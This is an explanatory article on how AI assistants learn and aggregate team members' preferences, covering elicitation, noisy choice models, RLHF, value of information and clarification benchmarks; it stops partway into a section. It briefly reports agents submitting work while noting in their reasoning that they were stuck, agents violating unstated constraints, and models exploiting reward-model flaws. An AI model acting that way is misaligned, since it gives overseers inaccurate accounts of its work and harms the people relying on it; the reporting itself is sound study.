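# How AI systems learn and combine the preferences of the people they work with

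## What does it mean for a system to learn what a team wants?

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding out what people want so that a system can act on it. Economists and decision analysts worked out most of its vocabulary for one person facing one decision, but AI assistants now often work for several people at once. A shared assistant is an AI system that takes requests from several people in a team. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announces one, in which everyone in a channel of the messaging service Slack gives work to the same instance of the company's assistant, Claude.

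Suppose three colleagues, Ruth, Deniz and Paul, share an assistant that is drafting a report for a client. Ruth tells it to keep the report to two pages, Deniz tells it to add a full section on methods, and Paul tells it to send the report on Thursday. The methods section will not fit in two pages, so Ruth's and Deniz's instructions conflict, but putting the methods in an appendix would satisfy them both. Ruth wants two pages because the client's director reads on her phone, and she would accept an appendix of any length. Deniz wants the methods included because an earlier client disputed the team's figures. He would also rather miss Thursday than send figures that nobody has checked, but he has not told anyone.

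Elicitation means deliberately getting information about preferences from a person, usually by asking. Asking Ruth one question about appendices would end the apparent quarrel over length. Preference inference means working out preferences from what a person says, chooses or does. If Deniz restores the table of sources every time somebody deletes it, the assistant can learn that he cares about traceable figures without asking him. Paul wants the report out on Thursday, Deniz wants the figures checked, and there may not be time for both. Further questions could show how much each of them minds, but the assistant would still need a way to turn several people's preferences into one decision or one ranking. This is called aggregation, and voting rules are its most familiar form. If the assistant aggregates too early, it can split the difference between Ruth and Deniz with three pages and half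 a methods section, a compromise that neither of them wanted or needed.

### Preferences, utilities and principals

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, whether or not they have stated it. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Machine-learning researchers usually call this a "reward function".

Utilities can represent how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order of their preferences. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the classic way to measure them, the standard gamble. Suppose Deniz's best outcome is a checked report on Thursday, with utility 1, and his worst is an unchecked report on Thursday, with utility 0. A checked report on Monday lies somewhere between. An interviewer offers him a choice between the Monday report for certain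 and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If he is indifferent when p is 0.8, the Monday report has a utility of 0.8, and the delay matters fairly little to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with the tools for representing strength of preference in this way. As on a temperature scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. A utility of 0.8 for Deniz and one of 0.8 for Paul therefore have no common unit, and adding them requires a further assumption.

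A principal is a person the system acts for and whose instructions count. Ruth, Deniz and Paul are principals. The client's director is not, although her reading habits matter because Ruth cares about them. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model each user of a shared assistant as a separate principal with their own utility function, level of authority and context that the other users cannot see. As Yang and colleagues point out, the training data for current language models normally has a single user role, so a team's messages typically reach the model as one user's text with names attached.

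A person's stated preference is what they say they want, and their revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. Ruth's stated preference is for two pages. If she then happily approves two pages with a nine-page appendix, her revealed preference is for a looser limit. Either may differ from her actual ranking, because her statement covers only what came to mind, and her choice depends on which options she had and how closely she looked at them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between choosing something and judging it better, as well as research in which the visual display of the options influenced what people preferred. Sometimes there may be no earlier ranking to discover, because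 the person forms the preference during the interaction. This is called a constructed preference.

Defining a preference as only a summary of behaviour would avoid these difficulties, but a slip of the mouse would then count as a preference, and a system that predicted someone's clicks could never be wrong about what they wanted. If preferences instead help cause behaviour, a system needs a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how a person's preferences produce their words and actions. An error in those assumptions, or in the set of preferences the system considers possible, is called a misspecification.

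### Why an instruction is only evidence

When Ruth wrote "two pages", she was thinking about a phone screen and did not consider appendices. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap for engineers who write reward functions for machines. The engineer makes sure that the function leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. When the machine later meets a situation the engineer never pictured, such as a new type of terrain, the same function can produce behaviour the engineer did not want. The paper proposes treating the written function as evidence about the engineer's real aim, and interpreting it in the context in which the engineer designed it.

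*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) treats an instruction as a partial policy, which specifies an action in some situations and gives no guidance in the rest. In the paper's model, a listener who takes instructions literally acts at random once the named action is unavailable. A description, such as "long documents are a nuisance for this client", carries information about the reward function itself and remains useful when the situation changes. By this account, most instructions will be underspecified in some situations, meaning that they leave out something the system needs to know to do the task well.

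Instructions are still strong evidence of what people want. People rarely say "two pages" when they want twenty, and any sensible model of a person will give great weight to their words. Instructions may also carry authority, which is separate from their value as evidence. Ruth may be entitled to two pages because she asked for them, even if the assistant has good reason to think she would like three.

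### The noisy choice model

Choices are evidence too, and a system needs some account of how reliable they are. The usual one is the noisy choice model, the assumption that people usually, but not always, pick the option with higher utility. For two options A and B, with utilities uA and uB, it takes this form:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. The Boltzmann model extends it to any number of options, with the chance of picking each one proportional to exp(β × its utility). β measures how closely the person's choices follow their utilities. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost never pick a worse option. If β = 1 and two options differ in utility by 1, the person has a 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, chance of picking the better one. If the two utilities are equal, the chance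 of picking either option is 50% whatever β is.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a derivation of the Boltzmann curve. Suppose a person settles for good enough, so that on average their choices fall short of the best available by some fixed amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern has the maximum entropy, which means it makes the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

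The model matters because a system can run it backwards. Suppose the assistant knows that Paul prefers either short summaries or long ones, with a utility gap of 1 in either case, and starts at 50/50 about which. Paul picks the short one. If he prefers short summaries, the probability of that choice was 73%; if he prefers long ones, it was 27%. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the choice:

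(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

The assistant is now 73% confident that Paul prefers short summaries. If he picks a short one again, the same calculation starts from 0.73 and ends at 0.88. Each choice multiplies the odds by exp(β × gap), here about 2.7, and a choice of the long summary would divide them by the same factor. The value of β that the assistant assumes therefore governs how fast it becomes sure:

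| β (utility gap of 1) | Chance that the person picks the better option | Assistant's confidence after two matching choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A wrong value of β can make the assistant overconfident. If it assumes β = 5 and Paul's choices really follow β = 1, then after a single choice it will be 99% confident of what he prefers, and it will be wrong in about 27% of cases. It also can't easily correct β from his choices, because only the product of β and the utility gap enters the formula. A careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can therefore produce identical data.

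The calculation also assumes that Paul's errors are independent. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's utilities as random noise, when many come from cognitive biases that push in one direction. Random errors cancel out over many choices but these biases don't, so under this model more data will only make the system more confident in the mistake.

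The system also has to assume what the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues apply the model to behaviour that hardly looks like a choice, such as switching a robot off. The person could have let the robot carry on, so it can infer that what it was about to do was probably worse than stopping. This gives the system much more evidence to learn from, but it can guess the options wrongly. For example, it might treat Paul's silence about a draft as a choice not to object when he never opened the file.

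### From decision analysis to RLHF

These ideas came together from separate fields. Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices systematically, built on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to develop interview methods such as the standard gamble. The interviews were long, and Chajewska and colleagues noted that people found the questions difficult and that many gave inconsistent answers even after training. In 2000 they proposed starting with a probability distribution over utility functions, perhaps learned from similar people, and asking only the question with the highest value of information, which is the one whose answer is expected to improve the decision most. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, extended this to planning sequences of questions with unreliable answers, and observed that a system can usually make the best decision without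 knowing all of a person's preferences. Around the same time, other researchers tried to recover a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. Their work later contributed to assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Methods for learning from comparisons developed in parallel, and a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues helped establish the approach now used to train most chatbots.

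Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rated higher, is the most common use of the noisy choice model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score, by maximising the probability that the noisy choice formula assigns to the annotators' choices. Last, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They add a penalty for drifting far from where it started, because the scores are imperfect and a model can learn to exploit their flaws.

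The procedure usually fits one reward function to everybody's ratings. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share the same preferences. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on annotators who use rating scales differently, notes that pooling their scores fits an average rater who corresponds to none of them. Suppose Ruth and Paul always choose the short version of a document and Deniz always chooses the long one. Two thirds of the pooled choices favour the short version, and with β = 1 the utility gap that best fits them is about 0.69. That gap describes a single person who mildly prefers short documents and picks a long one by mistake a third of the time, which is not true of anyone on the team. Pooling also aggregates preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) likens the result to a voting rule.

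Lambert and colleagues cite studies in which reward models agreed with human judgements only about 60 to 75% of the time. They suggest that this low agreement may reflect differences between users as well as error.

One response is to give each annotator a separate β, so that reliable people count for more. This helps with careless annotators, but it does little for Deniz. If everyone shares one reward function and β cannot be negative, the best fit for someone who consistently disagrees with the majority is β = 0, the value for a person who chooses at random. The system would then ignore Deniz as unreliable, even though he chooses reliably and wants something different. Researchers have also built reward models that differ from person to person. These can represent Deniz's preferences correctly, but they have fewer choices to learn from for each person, and someone still has to settle the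 disagreement between Deniz and his colleagues.

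## How does a system decide which question to ask?

Every question takes someone's time, so an assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. Decision analysts judge this by the value of information, which is how much they expect learning the answer first to improve the decision.

Suppose Paul asks the shared assistant for a note on a new market without saying how long it should be. The assistant estimates from his past requests that he wants a short brief with probability 0.6 and a full analysis with probability 0.4. The right document is worth 10 to him and the wrong one is worth 0. Asking him a question subtracts 1 from the value of whichever document he gets.

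If the assistant acts without asking, it should write the brief, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If it asks first, and Paul's answers are always right, he gets a document worth 10, minus 1 for the question, for a total of 9. The answer raises the expected value of the decision from 6 to 10, so the value of information is 4, well above the 1 subtracted for asking.

But Paul might be in a hurry and misread the question. Suppose his answers are right only 80% of the time, whichever document he wants. By Bayes' rule, the answer "brief" raises the probability that he wants a brief from 0.6 to 0.86, and the answer "full analysis" lowers it to 0.27. In both cases the assistant does best to follow the answer, and it will then be right 80% of the time. Asking is therefore worth 8 − 1 = 7, which is still more than 6.

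Now suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure that Paul wants a brief. Acting at once is worth 9. If Paul answers "full analysis", the probability that he wants a brief falls only to 0.69, because a mistaken answer from someone who wants a brief (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) is more likely than a correct one from someone who doesn't (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The assistant would write the brief whatever he said, so the question is worth nothing and asking it wastes 1.

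| Starting probability of "brief" | Act at once | Ask, answers always right | Ask, answers right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

In general, for a question q with possible answers r and a set of possible decisions d:

Value of information(q) = Σ P(r) × max EU(d given r) − max EU(d)

EU is expected utility, and each maximum is over the decisions. Before subtracting any penalty for asking, the value of a question can't be negative, since the system can always ignore the answer. It is zero whenever no answer would change the decision, however uncertain the system remains.

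The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, so an overconfident system tends to skip the questions that would correct it. If the assistant is 90% sure that Paul wants a brief when his past requests justify only 50%, it won't ask, and it will write the wrong document half the time.

The formula can't settle a team's decision by itself, because different people's utilities have no common unit, but it can help the assistant choose whom to ask. Ruth's answer about an appendix could make it unnecessary to ask Deniz how strongly he feels about the methods section, so the assistant should ask her first.

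### Planning a series of questions

Chajewska and colleagues tried the approach on prenatal testing. The two tests in their model detect chromosomal abnormalities but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends heavily on how a woman regards each outcome. The researchers estimated a starting distribution from utility functions that an earlier study collected from 51 pregnant women, holding some back to test the method. Their program keeps picking the most valuable next question until the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a set threshold.

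For a model with 108 outcomes, the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose threshold, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a strict one. The average loss of utility under the loose threshold was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the answers came from stored utility functions, so the test didn't include the fatigue and contradictions that occur when people are interviewed.

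Picking the best single question each time is a "myopic" strategy, and it can perform very badly. Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes, six of which form a ring. The person values two neighbouring outcomes in the ring at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each. All six neighbouring pairs are equally likely to be the favourites. For each pair, the system can take a decision that yields either member with equal probability. It can also pick the safe seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

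If the system asks whether the person likes outcome 1 and the answer is yes, the favourites must be either 1 and 2 or 6 and 1. Betting on 1 and 2 yields 0.95 if that is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, an average of 0.725, so the safe outcome is still better. A "no" leaves four possible pairs and even worse odds. Since neither answer changes the decision, the question has no value by the myopic calculation, and the same is true of every other question of this kind. A myopic system would therefore ask nothing and choose the safe outcome, which yields 0.75. But a second question after that "yes" would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. With reliable answers, three questions are always enough to identify the pair. Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question, so they reduce utility by at most 0.06, for a gain of 0.20.

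Boutilier's remedy is to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's utility function, and at each step the system can either ask a question or make its final decision. If b is the system's current belief about the utility function, and b′ its belief after hearing answer r, then (leaving out a discount on later steps) the value of being in that position is:

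V(b) = the larger of: max EU(d given b), and max over q of [ Σ P(r) × V(b′) − cost(q) ]

V appears on both sides, so a question's value includes the value of the further questions it makes worthwhile. Calculating V takes a great deal of computation. Even with four outcomes, Boutilier's program needed over three hours of preparation on a 2002 computer, though it could then choose each question in a fraction of a second. Its approximations were also so loose that it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. The model also assumes that the person's utility function stays the same throughout the interview, so it can't account for constructed preferences.

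### Asking without a prior

These methods need probabilities to start from, and with a new colleague the assistant may have no good reason to choose 0.6 over 0.3. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, avoid the problem by keeping only a set of utility functions that the person might have. For each option x, the system works out the most that the person could lose by getting x instead of their best option:

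Maximum regret(x) = max over possible u, and over every option y, of [ u(y) − u(x) ]

It then recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. This criterion is called minimax regret.

Suppose there is a third option for Paul's note, a brief with an appendix. The assistant knows only that the short brief is worth between 3 and 10 to him, the full analysis between 3 and 8, and the brief with an appendix between 6 and 7. If the assistant picks the brief with an appendix, the most Paul could lose is 4, which happens if that version is worth 6 and the short brief is worth 10. He could lose more with either of the other two, so the assistant recommends the brief with an appendix.

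*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes a strategy for choosing questions based on the recommended option and the rival responsible for its worst case. In the strategy's simplest form, the system asks about whichever of the two has the wider range of possible values, splitting that range in half. Here it would ask whether the short brief is worth more than 6.5, which it could put to Paul as a standard gamble.

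| Option | Possible value at the start | Maximum regret at the start | After "yes, more than 6.5" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short brief | 3 to 10 | 5 | **1.5** | 5 |
| Full analysis | 3 to 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Brief with appendix | 6 to 7 | **4** | 4 | **2** |

Bold marks the recommendation at each stage. Either answer cuts the worst-case loss from 4 to 2 or less. A question that split the range for the full analysis instead would leave that loss at 4, whatever Paul said.

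Boutilier and colleagues tested the strategy on a simulated car-rental problem with 150 unknown utility values. Maximum regret started at about 18% of the value of the best choice and fell below 2% after 80 questions. Few people would answer 80 questions about a rental car, but the paper suggests that that many is reasonable for high-stakes purchases. A simpler strategy, which always halves the widest range anywhere in the problem, did much worse because it wasted questions on combinations that weren't on offer.

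Minimax regret can be too cautious. Even with excellent evidence that Paul loves short briefs, the assistant would recommend the appendix version until it could rule out the bad case completely. Adding an option that nobody would pick can also change which of the other options it recommends. Boutilier and colleagues reply that believable priors over utility functions are hard to construct, and that some users want a guarantee. They mention procurement clients who objected to the risk of missing savings even when that risk was low.

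Wrong answers are perhaps a more serious problem for an assistant working with people. The simulated customers always answered accurately. If Paul mistakenly says "no" to the question about the short brief, the system will discard his real utility function and then offer a false guarantee.

The method also has the problem of looking only one question ahead. Wang and Boutilier first consider choosing the question with the best guaranteed improvement. This can stall because every available question may have an answer that improves nothing. In their tests, weighting each answer by its probability worked considerably better, although it means using probabilities again to choose the questions.

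### Comparisons that people can judge

Roboticists face a similar problem, but the people they ask usually can't put a number on a movement. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that instead shows a person two possible trajectories for a car and asks which is better. The system keeps a distribution over possible reward functions and generates the pair of trajectories whose comparison should remove the most volume from it. In driving simulations, the system reached the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions.

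A pair can look ideal by this measure and still be useless. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that needs to know how fast to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. The comparison that splits the range most evenly is something like 4.9 against 5.1 metres per second. A perfect judge's answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but a person can't see the difference and will have to guess.

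Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking a person to choose between two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score for volume removal. The person picks each one half the time, whatever their reward function, so every hypothesis loses half its weight after either answer. This counts as removing half the volume, but the robot has learned nothing because the hypotheses' relative weights are unchanged.

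They recommend maximising information gain instead:

Information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the reward function were known

Both terms are measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is large when the robot can't predict what the person will choose. The second is large when even someone with known preferences would be close to guessing, as when they value the options at 4.9 and 5.1. If two hypotheses about the person's preferences are equally likely and favour opposite options, the noisy choice model with β = 1 gives an information gain of about 0.16 bits when the options differ in utility by 1, about 0.94 bits when they differ by 5, and none when they are equally good. Maximising information gain therefore favours questions that are easy to answer, without a separate rule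 for doing so.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 participants on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 on a task using a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. The researchers also compared the resulting behaviour in the two simulated tasks, where participants preferred what the system had learned from those questions. The samples were small, but the method also learned faster in simulations of four tasks. It still depends on a model of people to predict which comparisons they will find easy.

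The paper also derives a rule for stopping: ask another question only if the information expected from the best one available outweighs the burden of asking it. Looking one question ahead is enough because information has diminishing returns, so later questions can't be expected to yield more than the best question available now. This differs from Boutilier's example, where questions are valued by how much they improve a decision, and a later question can make an earlier one far more valuable.

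However, the number of bits a question yields is an imperfect measure of how much it improves decisions. When the assistant was already 90% sure that Paul wanted a brief, asking him a question he would answer correctly 80% of the time yielded about 0.1 bits, but no answer would have changed the document. Someone also has to decide how many bits are worth a minute of Paul's time.

### Letting a language model write the questions

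All the methods so far need a designer to list in advance what might matter, such as speed or length. A language model can ask about things nobody listed. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this generative active task elicitation (GATE). In the paper's example, someone describing their taste in news mentions science but forgets to mention tennis until asked about hobbies.

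They tested three versions, in which the model wrote open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or examples for the person to label. In the main comparison condition, participants wrote a description of their preferences themselves. The article task had two more comparison conditions, in which participants labelled real articles that were either picked at random or selected to cover a range of topics. The experiment had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. Each person had five minutes. GPT-4 then predicted each participant's judgements on new cases.

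| Task | New cases to predict | Result for open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which articles would this person like? | 16 articles | Better than written descriptions and both kinds of labelling |
| When does this person think it is acceptable to steal bread? | 28 scenarios | About the same as written descriptions |
| Which email addresses does this person think are valid? | 54 addresses | Better than written descriptions |

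The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer, with extra credit for methods that learned quickly. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less. In the email task, though, only the version of GATE that gave participants examples to label did significantly better than asking nothing. Part of the advantage over written descriptions in that task may come from how little the descriptions helped.

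Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's minds. For each test case, the share of participants answering "yes" was similar whether they had talked to the model or written a description. This is some evidence that the model didn't plant preferences, although the shares could also be similar if some people changed their minds in opposite directions and the changes cancelled out.

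The model in these experiments was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may well ask better questions. The procedure was only a prompt to ask something informative and easy to answer. It included no explicit record of what was still uncertain, and the questions stopped at the five-minute limit.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a probability calculation, using investment advice as its example. The calculation keeps 200 candidate sets of weights for factors such as risk and fees, each with a probability, and initialises them with data from a survey of investors. The system generates several kinds of question, including comparisons of portfolios and questions about strict rules. It scores each question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the available portfolios, and adjusts the scores to favour kinds of question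 that have worked well so far. The language model then puts the highest-scoring question into words. When the person answers in free text, the language model rates what the answer implies about each factor, and the calculation updates the probabilities. Because the scores concern the ranking of portfolios the person could buy, they are closer to the value of information than a measure of uncertainty about all the weights would be.

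With simulated investors, GUIDE made better early recommendations than two earlier systems and language models on their own, but its mix of question types made later recommendations less stable. *BED-LLM* (2025) applies similar calculations to film recommendations. Across 200 simulated viewers, its recommendations received higher ratings than those of a language model simply told to ask questions. The simulated viewers were language models, each acting out a written description of someone's taste. Real people are less likely to have such settled preferences to draw on when they answer.

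It may also be possible to train the model itself to choose good questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) trained a small language model to imitate a program that tracks probabilities and picks questions by information gain. On a film-recommendation puzzle, the average position of the recommended film improved from the middle of the ranking to the top tenth. On a word-guessing puzzle, the number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4. Training on questions chosen by information gain consistently worked better than training on random ones. The skill did not carry over to a family of tasks absent from training, which is a serious limitation for a shared assistant whose next request could be about almost anything.

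## Do today's assistants ask when they should?

An assistant can err by guessing when it should ask, for example by writing Paul a full analysis when he wanted a brief. It can also err by asking when the answer wouldn't change what it does or when it could have looked the answer up. Whether it should ask depends on whether the value of the information outweighs the interruption.

The number of questions an assistant asks doesn't measure how well it chooses when to ask. Suppose Paul sends ten requests, and five of them leave out something the assistant needs to know. One assistant asks about exactly those five and makes no errors. Another asks only about the five complete requests, so it makes ten errors, five by asking when it didn't need to and five by guessing when it should have asked. Both assistants ask about half of the requests. An assistant can also choose the right request but ask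 about the wrong detail, such as the font when the length is missing.

### Scoring both errors

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a test that penalises both errors. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and planted three to five "blockers" in each. Some blockers are missing details, such as a query about "quick pit stops" with no time limit. Others are ambiguities or contradictions. An agent can't pass a task without resolving every blocker. It can put questions to a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the missing detail if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The score combines two fractions:

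Precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions asked

Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that never asks has a recall of zero. One that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is about 15%.

| Model | Tasks | Pass rate, nothing missing | Pass rate, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
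|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
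| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The pass rate is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts. GPT-5.4 erred mostly by guessing. Over half of its questions were relevant, but it left about three quarters of the blockers unresolved. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved far more blockers, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. In 45% of the cases the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

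The pass rates make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a single missed blocker fails the whole task. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four 13% of the time. Every task also needs several questions, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent interrupts someone whose request was already complete. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

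### Which gaps do the damage

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of missing information. Each of its 48 tasks had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, over 20,160 runs.

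| What the request leaves out | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Estimate if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal usually gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. But an agent that doesn't know about a constraint finishes as often as before and breaks the rule in the process. Deniz's unspoken rule against sending unchecked figures is one such constraint. A shared assistant could email the report on Thursday, and nothing would stop it.

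Nobody replied to the agents' questions in this experiment. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took every run in which a system asked a question and replaced its result with that system's average result on the complete request. This generously assumes that one question recovers everything that was missing. Even so, the success rate on requests with missing constraints rises only to 3.2%.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software around the model. When requests were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. A company could therefore change how often its assistant asks without changing the model.

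In these benchmarks, researchers chose what to leave out, but in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) the omissions came from simulated users. A language model played 44 characters, including experts, older adults and people working to a deadline, and put each of 74 web tasks into the words of four of them. Nine models then attempted the tasks given only these requests, and could ask up to five questions. On average, they met 69% of a task's requirements with the original instructions and 44% with a character's version.

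The agents rarely asked questions. They asked 609 over all 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24% of those concerned a requirement the user had omitted.

Making an agent ask more doesn't solve this. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion score on the characters' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks that involved taking an action, such as ordering food, the requirement lowered completion from 0.583 to 0.472 even when the agent had the original instructions, because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't part of the task.

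Better questions would also recover only part of the loss. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs that scored lower with a character's request than with the original. In 59.9% of them, the agent acted on what the user asked for but got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements that the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user had asked to see a draft or review the work first, and the scoring program counted this as a failure.

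### When an answer comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as a task proceeds. They took 84 incomplete requests and, instead of waiting for the agent to ask, inserted a message with the missing information partway through. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent normally needs when the request includes that information.

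They expected the value to fall as the agent commits itself:

Value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60% of them did, an answer at that point can keep at most 40% of its original value. Almost every action depends on the goal, while an input, such as which file to use, affects only some of the steps. Answers about the goal should therefore lose value fastest.

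| Missing information | Benchmark | Told at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | MCP-Atlas (short tasks with tools) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal | SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
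| Constraint | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The numbers are the average chance of at least one success in three attempts. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal provides nearly its full benefit at 10% of the way through the task and almost none by halfway. That steep early drop is based on only 18 model-task pairs. The code-repair results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, because late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all led to better results than no answer. On a third benchmark, which simulates office work, timing made little difference, though agents rarely succeeded even with complete information.

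Gulati and colleagues recommend confirming the goal within the first few actions, asking about inputs before the halfway point, and ideally settling constraints before the work begins. But an assistant can't ask everything at the start, because some gaps only appear during the work. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database and left it only the request, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. So before writing anything, the shared assistant should ask Paul whether he wants a brief, but it may not realize it needs to ask which sales figures to use until it opens two files with conflicting numbers.

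By default, the models in this study asked about goals too late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The two models differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that Claude's questions were better.

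### Stating an assumption instead

An assistant can also state what it is assuming and carry on. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at how often this is done by deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They removed details from the questions in three benchmarks, modelling the changes on what three junior researchers had left out of the first drafts of their own questions.

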